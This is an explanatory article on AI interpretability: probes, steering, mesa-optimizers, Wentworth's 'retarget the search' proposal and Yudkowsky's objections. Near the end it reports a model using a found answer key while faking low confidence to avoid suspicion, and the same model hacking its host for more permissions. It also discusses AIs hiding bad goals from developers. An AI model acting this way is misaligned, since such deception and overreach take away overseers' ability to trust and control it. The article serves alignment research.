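# Whether the Internal Thinking of Advanced AI Can Be Read and Redirected

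## What it means to read or redirect an AI system's thinking

An AI system's internal thinking is the processing between its input and its output, and interpretability is the field that studies it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, hope to use interpretability to find what a system represents as true and what it is aiming at, and to change the aim if it is wrong. Whether this can work depends on how the system is organised internally, which nobody decides in advance for present-day AI.

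In ordinary software, a programmer decides where information is stored. The programmer of a route finder, for example, puts the destination in a named variable, which a colleague can look up and change. Neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all advanced AI, are trained instead. Engineers choose the network's general layout and a measure of how well it does its training task. A training algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, in small steps that improve the score. This procedure does not specify any variables, beliefs or goals. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. If a trained network does store a destination somewhere, researchers have to discover where.

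### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers: hundreds of them in a small model, tens of thousands in a large one. The list then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it:

new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

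The attention part brings in information from the lists of earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token's list separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, so the layers communicate through it. The stream itself does no processing.

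*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean a single value that comes out of the non-linear function in a layer's feed-forward part. The layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies the non-linear function to get the neuron's activation, n. It then adds n times a fixed vector, different for each neuron, to the stream. A neuron therefore works roughly as a pattern detector with a standard response. More broadly, an activation is any number that the network computes while it processes an input, including the numbers in the stream. Unlike weights, activations change from one input to the next.

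Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore have no particular reason to expect a single position in the stream's list of numbers to mean anything, so they look for directions instead. A feature is a pattern of activations, often a direction of this kind, that stands for one concept. Researchers have more reason to expect a single neuron to be meaningful, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. They still disagree about whether single neurons usually have one meaning or whether networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, a proposal called superposition.

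### Reading, steering and ablation

Researchers read a concept from activations by training a detector, called a probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran questions with true and false answers through a model and recorded the residual stream h at the last token. A probe is a direction w, and its score for a text is w·h, calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A good probe gives true answers higher scores than false ones, including answers that were not used to fit it.

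Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, researchers replace the activation h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the mean difference, which is the average activation over texts that show the concept minus the average over texts that do not.

Ablation removes part of a model's activity to test whether a behaviour depends on it. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) set the activations of chosen neurons to zero, left all others alone and examined what changed. A large change is evidence that the behaviour depended on those neurons. No change is harder to interpret because, as Che and Li (2026) warn in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, removing one component can leave the behaviour intact when others carry the same information.

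### Legible and targetable

Internal processing is legible if people can translate it into correct statements about what the system represents or is doing. It is targetable if people can change it and get the effect on behaviour that they intended, including in new situations. Processing can have either property without the other, although much steering work pushes along a direction that somebody first found by reading.

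Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models the coordinates of engineering sketches as plain text and asked them to name the relation between two elements, such as parallel or tangent, from eight options. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0.125, probes on the models' activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73, while the models' own answers about the same pairs scored between 0.03 and 0.34. The researchers tried steering three of the models, but this did not reliably move their answers to the chosen relation. Light retraining on 400 labelled pairs substantially improved the answers, so the models' failure to use the information was not permanent.

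A flexible classifier reached about 0.70 from the raw numbers of the sketches, without a language model, which casts some doubt on how much the probes had read. Sharkey and colleagues stress that this is a general weakness of probes, which detect correlations that the network may not use.

Geometry also helps explain why a direction that detects a concept well can be poor for steering. Suppose that true answers differ from false ones along some direction, but that the length of an answer shifts activations along an overlapping direction. A good detector tilts away from the overlap so that length no longer disturbs its score. The tilt doesn't help with steering, because it moves the activations along something other than the difference between true and false. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from such a noise-corrected detector to the plain mean difference, and tested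 each one for both detection and steering, holding the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for detection.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six models of the Pythia family through training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest saved version of each model. But steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than random pushes in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage. This is evidence against reusing a probe's direction to steer a model, but it leaves largely open whether some other direction would have worked.

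The opposite case is control without understanding. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. To find where the model kept a fact, they scrambled the subject of the sentence ("Paris", say), which made the right answer unlikely, then restored the original activations at one place and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. Separately, they overwrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer. Edits at layer 6 worked almost perfectly, although many of the facts seemed to sit elsewhere. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in the edits' success, and adding where the fact appeared to sit raised this to 94.8%. The researchers got similar results with other methods of locating and editing facts.

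Che and Li provide a second case, from a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B. Earlier researchers had published a feature that tracks whether a question concerns something unfamiliar to the model. Pushing strongly along this feature makes the model decline to answer. But when Che and Li set the feature to values it takes on ordinary inputs, the model's rate of declining barely changed. The strong push therefore appears to work through a different mechanism from the one that makes the model decline in ordinary use.

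The later layers of a network respond mainly to a small number of directions in the residual stream, which partly explains both kinds of failure. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) measured how strongly the later layers of four models respond to small movements in different directions, and found nearly all the sensitivity in a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions available. A concept can be readable along a direction that barely affects the later layers, so pushing along it does nothing. Many different pushes can also have the same effect, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in activations into a change in output. If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so pushing along v + v₀ has the same effect as pushing along v. Success with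 one vector therefore does not reveal which direction the model uses.

The sensitive directions also vary with context. Shafran and Geva found that a push that promotes a concept in one context can suppress it in another, so an edit may not hold in new situations. But when they confined probes to the sensitive directions, steering improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection fell by only 3%.

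### The parts of a mind

All these experiments concern single concepts or facts. A more ambitious hope is to find and change a system's goal, which is possible only if the system has one. General intelligence, the ability to handle almost any kind of problem, is often assumed to have four parts. A world model represents how things are and how they would change. A goal determines which outcomes count as success. A planner uses the world model to look for actions that lead to the goal, and a set of habits links familiar situations directly to responses without looking ahead.

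Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, made an early attempt at a full account. It has five levels, each resting on the ones below: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A goal is a description, built from concepts, of an event that the system's decisions and actions work to bring about. Beliefs connect conditions to consequences. In one mental process, the system searches for a belief whose consequence matches the goal, then makes the condition a subgoal. If the goal is a lit room, the belief that flipping the switch lights the lamp makes flipping the switch a subgoal. Yudkowsky argued that planning also requires reasoning forward from the available actions and checking for bad side effects, and he scorned the search for a single essence of intelligence.

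If goals consist of concepts, as in Yudkowsky's account, then anyone who wants to write in a new goal first needs to find suitable concepts in the system. But Yudkowsky was writing about deliberately designed minds, whose designers would know where the goals were. For a trained network, his list of parts is only a set of hypotheses.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may itself be an optimizer, in which case they call it a mesa-optimizer (*mesa*, for "below", is their counterpart to *meta*, for "above"). No programmer wrote the objective that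 guides a mesa-optimizer's search. They compare this to evolution, which selected for the spread of genes and produced human beings, who make their own plans and sometimes plan to have no children.

Alignment therefore has two parts. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue that objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate a failure of inner alignment with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may skilfully head for the red objects. The training score could not have shown this, so it is appealing to look for the goal inside the system and, as retargeting proposals suggest, replace it there.

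### A planner and a table on a small grid

How hard it would be to replace a system's goal depends on the form the goal takes inside the system. For example, an agent on an open five-by-five grid might move one square at a time to the top-left corner and stop. Two quite different programs could control it.

One is a planner that stores the goal's row and column as a variable (a, b), with the value (1, 1). The distance to the goal from row r and column c is |r − a| + |c − b|. At each step the planner computes this distance for every neighbouring square and moves to the one nearest the goal, choosing a vertical move if there is a tie. From row 3, column 4, the distance is 2 + 3 = 5. Moving up or left would reduce it to 4, so the agent breaks the tie by going up.

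The other program is a table of 25 entries, one for each square, and it doesn't calculate distances or search. Training filled in the table while the goal was the top-left corner. For example, the entry for row 3, column 4 is "up".

The two programs produce the same path from any starting square, so someone who only watched the agent could not tell which was in control. This is why Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure rather than its behaviour.

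Now suppose someone wants the agent to go to the bottom-right corner. In the planner this takes one edit, from (1, 1) to (5, 5). In the table all 25 entries must change. Shortest routes to the old corner use only up and left, shortest routes to the new one use only down and right, and "stay" has to move from one corner to the other. Here each cell gives the old entry, then the new one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
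|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | stay / ↓ | ← / ↓ | ← / ↓ | ← / ↓ | ← / ↓ |
| Row 2 | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ |
| Row 3 | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ |
| Row 4 | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ | ↑ / ↓ |
| Row 5 | ↑ / → | ↑ / → | ↑ / → | ↑ / → | ↑ / stay |

A partial edit does not take the agent part of the way to a new goal. If someone changes only the entry for row 3, column 4 to "down", the agent steps down from that square, reaches an entry that still says "up", and moves back and forth between the two squares forever. The table is still easy to read, since anyone can see that the arrows all lead to the top-left corner. But no entry contains the goal, so it can't be changed in one place.

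Easy redirection doesn't require search, either. A larger table with 25 moves for each of the 25 possible goals, 625 entries in all, would also respond to a change in one variable, as long as training had filled in the moves for the new goal. A real network could resemble any of these programs, or it could plan in some situations and use a table in others.

People hold four competing views about whether the thinking of powerful AI systems can be read and redirected. The first is that such a system will contain a planner that people can point at a goal of their choosing. The second is that its thinking will be too alien for that. The third is that it will contain no single goal to redirect, and the fourth is that people can realistically aim to read only part of its thinking. These views differ on five questions: whether AI systems form the concepts people use (the natural abstraction hypothesis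 is that they largely will), whether people can understand individual neurons, whether they can read a model's unspoken thoughts, whether trained networks contain plans and goals that people can change, and whether reading a model's internals exposes hidden motives.

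## The view that an AI's planner can be pointed at a chosen goal

On the most hopeful of the four views, a powerful AI system will resemble the planner on the grid, with a goal that people can find and replace. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) gives the best-known version of this idea. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was responding to people who proposed elaborate schemes for aligning systems like today's, such as having AI systems debate each other. They would remark that their scheme would work much better with good interpretability tools, then go back to the scheme. Wentworth argued that with good enough tools nobody would need the scheme, because people could set the system's goal directly. He called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

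The strategy rests on two assumptions. One is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the system ends up with an internal concept for something people would be content to have it pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, which is roughly a willingness to let people correct the system or shut it down. The other assumption is that training produces a mesa-optimizer, as Hubinger and colleagues argued it might, and that its search is general-purpose, meaning that it can take many different goals as input. Given both, people would:

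1. find the system's internal concept for the chosen target;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

If this succeeds, inner alignment stops being a problem. With the agent in the red-door maze, for example, someone would write "door" into the place where the search gets its goal. People would still have to solve outer alignment by deciding what the system should pursue. Wentworth thinks this is still real progress because it removes one hard part of alignment and leaves a simpler problem. He complains that other proposals move the hard part from one black box to another, and he offers this one as a baseline for thinking about them.

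However, the claim to have eliminated the inner alignment problem holds only if the third step works. The edit has to affect whatever governs the system's behaviour, and the steering experiments showed that an edit can easily fail to do so.

### Why training might produce a general planner

By "search", Wentworth meant any process that takes a goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan that achieves it well, however the process works inside. Many readers thought he meant producing complete plans more or less at random and throwing out the bad ones, which is far too slow for real problems. People evidently have something like the process Wentworth described. In the discussion under his post, he gave the example of a man whose job over a couple of years had included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas.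 The man had done most of these tasks only once, and did them decently.

Wentworth expects the same in trained systems mainly because problems break into subproblems. A good program for finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle works out how to get to places along the way, such as Sacramento or Portland, instead of listing complete routes and comparing them. Getting to Sacramento is itself a route-finding problem, so the program can solve it with the same procedure and a different destination. This works only if the procedure accepts different destinations, so a planner with Seattle built in couldn't be reused for its own subproblems.

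One planner that a system can use for every piece of a problem also takes up less of the network than a separate planner for each piece. Wentworth argues that training favours compactness. If a solution needs only some of the network's weights, the others can take almost any value without spoiling it, so many more settings of the weights produce a compact solution than a sprawling one, and training is more likely to find a compact one. On the grid, the planner's one formula replaced hundreds of table entries. For a system trained on a wide variety of problems, the most compact solution may be a few general parts. Hubinger and colleagues had argued for mesa-optimizers on similar grounds. Wentworth adds the reason for expecting a replaceable goal, since a mesa-optimizer could just as well have a single fixed objective.

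This argument is about what we should expect training to favour. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that training selects strongly for speed as well as compactness, and that specialised shortcuts are faster than search.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of goal

Wentworth agrees that efficient search needs heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which options to look at first. These could ruin the plan to redirect a system by replacing its goal. If the system's heuristics were all about the old goal, its planner would look at the wrong options first when given a new one.

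He replies that heuristics can be made by a general method, which computer scientists call relaxation. The planner drops some of the problem's constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the solution as a guide to the full one. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store needs free time, a store, enough petrol and a way to stop the frozen food melting. If they are short of time, they can begin by ignoring the other constraints. They choose one of the few gaps in their calendar, pick the store closest to where they will be, and fill in the details later.

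In a maze, the walls are the constraint to drop. Without them, the shortest way to the exit is a straight line, and the length of that line is a rough guide to which parts of the maze to explore first.

The planner on the five-by-five grid already used a distance of this kind, |r − a| + |c − b|, where (a, b) is the goal. Suppose a wall fills the first four squares of row 2, leaving a gap at column 5. The agent starts at row 3, column 4, and the goal is still (1, 1). The formula still gives a distance of 5, but the shortest path goes through the gap and takes 7 steps. The old planner would fail because it would follow the wall left and then move back and forth at the edge of the grid.

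A standard algorithm called A* uses the same formula with more care. For each square it adds the steps needed to get there from the start, g, to the wall-free estimate of the steps remaining, h, and it always explores next from the square with the lowest total:

total = g + h

The squares to the left of the start have a total of 5, so A* tries them first. When those lead nowhere, it tries squares with a total of 7, which include the whole route through the gap, and reaches the goal. It never explores row 5, where every total is at least 9. Changing only a and b would send the agent to (5, 5) instead. The estimate h updates automatically, and the map of the wall stays the same.

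Wentworth expects most heuristics from relaxation to depend much more on the environment than on the goal, because most of the constraints come from the environment. The laws of physics limit any plan, and so does a shortage of time or money. A busy person, for example, does well to fix a time first when planning either a meeting or a holiday. A system can also cache its solutions to recurring subproblems, and many of these will be useful for a new goal.

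Mazes are an easy case, however. A commenter under the post brought up Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with extensive specialised knowledge about which positions win. If someone wanted it to have as many pawns as possible instead, the search could be given the new goal, but the knowledge of winning positions and the stored endgame tables would be nearly useless. The commenter expected most trained systems to lean towards such specialisation because it makes them much faster. One reply was that such systems would not be general intelligences, which pose most of the danger. That seems right about Stockfish, but a general system could still have goal-specific knowledge in the areas where it had trained most. It would then pursue a new goal competently in some areas and clumsily in others.

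A planner that calls itself on subproblems will have many goals, and Wentworth proposed replacing only the outermost one. The system must stay free to set its own subgoals on the way to the target that people have chosen. He thought that people could do this even to an adult human if they could read and edit the brain, although the result would be a single-minded creature quite unlike an ordinary person. He observed that most people rely largely on stored habits and seldom use their planner to its full capacity.

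Readers were still arguing about the human case years later, under Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). One defended retargeting by arguing that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and the plans they come up with aren't much worse than the plans for their real goals. So the ability to plan, at least over short periods, appears to be largely independent of the goal. Another reader agreed that a planner can take on a goal for ten minutes, but doubted that it has any slot for one that lasts fifty years. This reader imagined someone alone on an island, edited to spend those years on a single hard problem in number theory, who would sooner or later wonder why they were working on it. An editor could try to remove the tendency to ask such questions, but solving a hard problem depends on asking what is worth working on next.

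### Why the world model may be the easiest part to read

Wentworth's strategy requires people to find both a concept and a planner. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argues that being able to read and edit a system's world model would be enough to align it, even if its plans, habits and values stayed opaque. Ruthenis also argues that the world model is the part people have the best chance of reading.

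The reasoning begins with cooperation between specialists, which Ruthenis had explored in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022). A customer wants a sculpture from an artist who can make a huge number of different ones. If there were only a few, the customer could ask for number 3, as long as both always used the same numbering. With a huge number, the customer has to describe the sculpture piece by piece, saying how many figures it has, how tall they are, and what expression each one wears. Each phrase also has to mean the same thing from one order to the next. An outsider who learned the rules of these messages could read any order.

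Ruthenis expects the parts of a capable network to be in a similar position. If a world model, a planner and a collection of habits do different work and depend on each other's results, training should settle on stable formats for the information they exchange. The world model is under the most pressure to be consistent because the planner needs access to all of it, since nobody can tell in advance which facts will matter to a plan. Ruthenis gives the example of a social deception whose success depends on the weather on Mars.

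If the world model uses one format throughout, researchers could work out that format and then read everything in it, instead of decoding concepts one at a time. Ruthenis compares this to receiving a pile of programs in an unknown programming language. Learning the language is hard, but afterwards every program is readable. Researchers would have to decipher each habit separately, because habits must send and receive signals in a regular form but need not work alike inside. Plans are more promising than habits, since a planner has to understand what it decided earlier. But their format may be far more complicated, and there is less reason to expect it to resemble human thought than there is for the world model, whose concepts at least describe a world that people also have concepts for.

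Interfaces should also be good places to intervene. Edits to a network often have unexpected side effects, and Ruthenis expects fewer of them in a channel that only carries messages between parts. An advanced system would probably also have to revise its world model as it learned, so it should already contain mechanisms for adding and altering concepts, which people could learn to use.

A legible world model would suffice because engineers could use it to train a system on what people care about, such as whether a tree is healthy. Without one, they mostly have to train on measurable stand-ins such as sensor readings. They could define the objective by the system's own concept of a healthy tree and train the system further towards that. They could also keep the world model, discard the rest, and train or write a new decision-maker to go with it. If they preferred Wentworth's strategy, they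 would already have the target, and Ruthenis suggests they might then not need to search for the planner. They should not count on reading a highly self-aware system's knowledge of its own mind. That knowledge would be a manual to everything else inside the system, but Ruthenis suspects that a system with such knowledge would already be too dangerous to examine.

All this assumes that networks have distinct parts. A reader of Ruthenis's earlier post, who had spent five years with the source code of the database engine InnoDB, doubted it. One of InnoDB's central functions runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. Twenty years of optimisation had produced code that worked well but, in this reader's opinion, had no clear internal boundaries. Another reader pointed out that comments divide the function into five phases, and that each decision in it uses only a few of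 the variables. But people had to read and maintain InnoDB, and a training algorithm has no such need, so even if InnoDB does have distinct parts, that would be little evidence that networks do.

Experiments on language models provided some evidence against a single world model. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't bring up the tower when the subject was Rome. A system that pooled its facts about Rome should have done so. Ruthenis suspects this is partly because researchers have not yet found the real world model, and partly because a unified one becomes useful only in more capable systems. For example, a system that plays chess and also argues with people can keep separate models for the two unless it argues with its opponent during a game. Connecting them then helps, because a heated argument may distract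 the opponent and the opponent's moves reveal how they think. If this explanation is right, edits to newer models should carry over to related subjects much better, since AI systems have become far more capable since Ruthenis wrote in January 2023.

### What a wrong target would do

Wentworth himself lists several reasons why retargeting might fail. People are unlikely to find a ready-made concept inside the system that matches what they want. They will probably have to compose the target from the concepts it does have, and some targets will be easier to express this way than others. He guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier than "human values". A few months later, in *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022), he gave up human values as the main immediate target and proposed to find out by experiment which targets an AI's concepts can express.

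Developers may also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when it is only partly formed. Otherwise the system could acquire a bad goal before they intervene, and a capable system with a bad goal has a reason to hide it from them.

His most serious concession concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wentworth doesn't consider the strategy robust enough to try on one, because a target that was slightly off could be fatal. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) he makes clearer which errors are the dangerous ones. Let U measure how good an outcome really is for people, and let V be the target that they write into the system. Suppose that U and V never differ by more than a small amount ε. The system picks the outcome x that scores highest on V, while the best outcome for people would have been y. Then

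U(x) ≥ V(x) − ε ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ U(y) − 2ε

and people lose at most 2ε. A target that is slightly wrong everywhere therefore does little harm.

A target that is accurate in familiar situations but badly wrong in some others causes trouble because a powerful optimizer tends to end up in those other situations. Wentworth gives the example of a Soviet nail factory. When planners judged it by the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they judged it by weight, it made big, useless lumps of metal. Both measures had seemed reasonable before the factory optimized for them. A superintelligence would have options that nobody had thought to check the target against.

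The AI's concepts might also change as it learns. A target written in the old concepts could then lose its meaning, so Wentworth would want a system that is good at translating its goals into the new ones.

The proposal assumes that AI systems form natural abstractions and that they develop a general planner, and either assumption could be false. Wentworth finds some comfort in both cases. If AI systems don't form natural abstractions, many rival proposals would fail too, and if they don't develop a general planner, they may not be very dangerous. But the latter is reassuring only if dangerous intelligence depends on such a planner, which he suggests only as a possibility.

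### How the plan stands

Retargeting is the last step, after a long stretch of theory, of a larger programme that Wentworth calls The Plan and reviews around the end of each year. He thinks that interpretability researchers tend to decide in advance what the units of a network's thought are, such as neurons or directions in activation space, and then find that their units stand for several unrelated things. Wentworth concludes that the researchers guessed the wrong units, though many others conclude that networks are inherently tangled. He sums up the lesson as "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology". He wants a theorem to establish which structures in a network will come to match which structures in the world. The same theorem would cover human brains, and so allow translation between a network's concepts and people's. He argues that it would make interpretability much more powerful even if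 trained systems turned out to have no general planner.

His confidence has fallen since 2021, when he gave The Plan better than even odds of working in time. In 2022 he thought it was going slightly better than expected, and guessed with 40% confidence that alignment researchers would converge within a year or two on decoding the internal language of networks. By *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) he had largely given up hope of such a shift across the field, and he put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

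He and his collaborator David Lorell had also tried to turn the theory into a product. They spent three to four months on an image editor that was supposed to find natural latents, their mathematical account of concepts that different minds would share, inside an image-generating network. Users could then make edits such as moving one person's head. The editor did not work very well, and the pair considered the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from its failure. The failure is weak evidence against the theory, since they had deliberately tried the quickest and crudest version of everything, but the theory has not yet been shown to allow the precise edits that retargeting would need.

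In the 2025 update, retargeting is still the final step of what Wentworth describes as a median plan, one among a range of possibilities. He and Lorell work mostly on natural abstraction because they believe it is also the bottleneck for nearly every other promising plan. They ask which properties of the physical world make certain concepts useful to any mind, and have proved some theorems about this. They also ask how a trained network represents the patterns it has picked up, which Wentworth calls "much more wide open". Anyone who wanted to write a goal into a network would need an answer to that second question.

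Time may be short for this work. At the end of 2024, Wentworth's best guess was that excitement about the new reasoning models was overblown and that about ten years remained, but he thought AI might be able to improve itself in only two or three years. Fast progress since then makes the shorter estimate look better. If it is right, he expects to hand some of the research to AI systems. He would still spend most of his own time on the foundations, because someone has to be able to tell real progress from what he calls slop.

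## The view that a powerful AI's thinking will be alien

Retargeting an AI requires that it contain a concept close to what people want, and Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people will find one they can use. The best-known statement of the case is *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In it he lists 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, built by anything like current methods, will kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, later put the case to a wider public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which includes a chapter on how AI companies approach alignment, titled "An Alchemy, Not a Science".

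Yudkowsky agrees with Wentworth about the planner. He thinks a fairly simple core structure explains why general intelligence exists, and he expects training to produce powerful optimizers that have it. He also thinks alignment is possible, and that we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without the textbook, people will be using immature methods, and these have to work the first time anyone runs a system capable of killing everyone, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake. So interpretability research could make real progress and still not be ready in time.

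### Concepts with no short translation

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nobody knew what the language model GPT-3 was thinking. He thought this was only partly because the model consists of a mass of numbers. Even someone who understood the numbers would, he thought, very likely find nothing that translated well into human thought. In his view, training on human writing doesn't solve the problem, because words record only the surface of what people think, and a system that learns from them has to work out the rest in its own way.

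An AI could talk to people well and still think in an alien way. In the discussion under one of his posts, Wentworth gave the extreme example of an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields, which in modern physics are what everything is made of. The AI's simulation of these fields would include people, and it could calculate which sounds from its speaker would lead to which results. It could pass an exam by predicting which answers would cause the grader to award marks. Yet it would never use the concept of a person, so anyone who wanted to give it a goal about people would have to write the goal in terms of fields.

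A commenter asked why this would matter, since the AI could always work out what people would call a "company", for example. Another replied that this works while there is a real person whose reactions the AI can predict. When the AI acts with nobody there to judge, "what a person would accept" has to refer to some stand-in inside the AI. The stand-in matched people's reactions during training but may not match them anywhere else.

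A more realistic worry than an AI that computes with quantum fields is that human concepts can be translated into an AI's terms, but the translation is so long that people would need great precision to write it into the system. Suppose a translation has k parts, people get each part right with a probability of 99%, and one mistake spoils the whole. The chance of success is then 0.99^k, which is about 90% for 10 parts and about 0.004% for 1,000. This result depends heavily on the assumption that one mistake spoils the whole. By Wentworth's own calculation, a target that is slightly wrong everywhere does people little harm, so the worry depends on whether a long translation would contain errors that are large in some situations.

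AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* gives a reason to expect long translations. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and a paragraph seems unlikely to be enough to explain what they do. If it were, a much smaller model would probably have been enough. But this argument is about explaining the whole model, and retargeting requires translating only one concept.

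Some of what today's models think can be translated into English. In *The Story So Far* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes AI interpreters that researchers train to turn another model's activations into plain English. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came across the answer key. According to the interpreter, the model planned to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious, and it then did so. This is a very human thought, and it counts against the strongest reading of what Yudkowsky wrote about GPT-3. However, such an interpreter can only answer in words and tends to guess when it can't interpret the activations, so it would be least reliable on thoughts that have no good translation.

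### One premise behind the disagreement

Wentworth thinks most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from whether a powerful AI would share human concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he compares two people's beliefs to two copies of a program that differ in a single setting. The copies may produce very different results, so it is useful to find that setting. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis.

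When Wentworth assumes that an AI's concepts would be alien and keeps the rest of his views, he reaches most of Yudkowsky's conclusions. Such an AI couldn't represent what human words mean, so it couldn't reliably follow instructions or take on human values. If it cared about "humans", it would care about its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that fit that version and used fewer resources. Interpretability would find only rough correlations that break down in new situations. A clever AI would also realise that its goals were bound to diverge from people's, which would give it a reason to hide them. Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable in such a world. He gives the premise about a 10–20% chance of being true, so even on his more hopeful view, the risk from this source alone is roughly 10–20%.

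Yudkowsky's reply under the post was more moderate than his list. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts involving actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, which depend on the workings of the mind that uses them. For example, people have a concept of something being easy to understand. An AI may have nothing like effort, and so may lack that concept. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method solves them. Yudkowsky considers human values and corrigibility heavily reflective too. If he is right, the concepts an AI shares with people will be of little use as targets, and the ones Wentworth wants to use will be missing or badly distorted.

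The best answer to this came from another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq. Human values do depend on what goes on inside people, but so does human behaviour, and an AI that has to predict the behaviour will need to represent its causes. People's behaviour is close enough to goal-directed that a compact model of them should include their goals. Bushnaq also expects the model to include the values people try, and mostly fail, to put into words, just as knowing the correct answer to a maths problem helps someone predict students' mistakes. An AI could represent human values without sharing them, but retargeting requires only that the representation exists. The answer works less well for corrigibility, which depends on the AI's own workings as well as on people's.

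Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim an AI at the right concept, even if the AI has that concept. He doubts that it can. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect training to do this either, and that his hopes rest on techniques like retargeting. That leaves them with a second open question, whether direct editing can reliably aim an AI at the right concept.

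### Knowing about a bad plan

Several of Yudkowsky's arguments would hold even if AI systems shared all our concepts, which suggests that Wentworth's single premise doesn't cover them all. In one, Yudkowsky assumes that people can read a system's plans. He points out that if researchers found a moderately capable AI planning to kill everyone, and its developer refused to run it, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable AI that wasn't planning this, and a less careful company might build a dangerous one two years later.

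The argument assumes that other developers keep going and that reading a plan does little to show how to change it. The second assumption would be false if retargeting worked, but there is some evidence for that assumption in today's models. Alexander describes how Anthropic investigated cases in which Mythos acted too aggressively, for example by hacking the computer it was running on to get more permissions. The researchers found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risks and hold back.

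Researchers learned from this failure, and sciences usually advance through such failures. Yudkowsky argues that researchers can't learn this way from a system that kills everyone when they get it wrong, and that practice on weaker systems won't reveal all the problems. For example, an AI might behave well to fool its developers, but he expects this only from very capable systems. If this problem appears about as early as the typical one, about half of the problems will appear even later.

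In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that measuring an AI is much easier than knowing what counts as a warning sign or what to do about one. They compare alignment researchers to doctors who believed in the four humours, whose plans would not have saved a patient from rabies, which modern doctors can easily treat soon after a bite.

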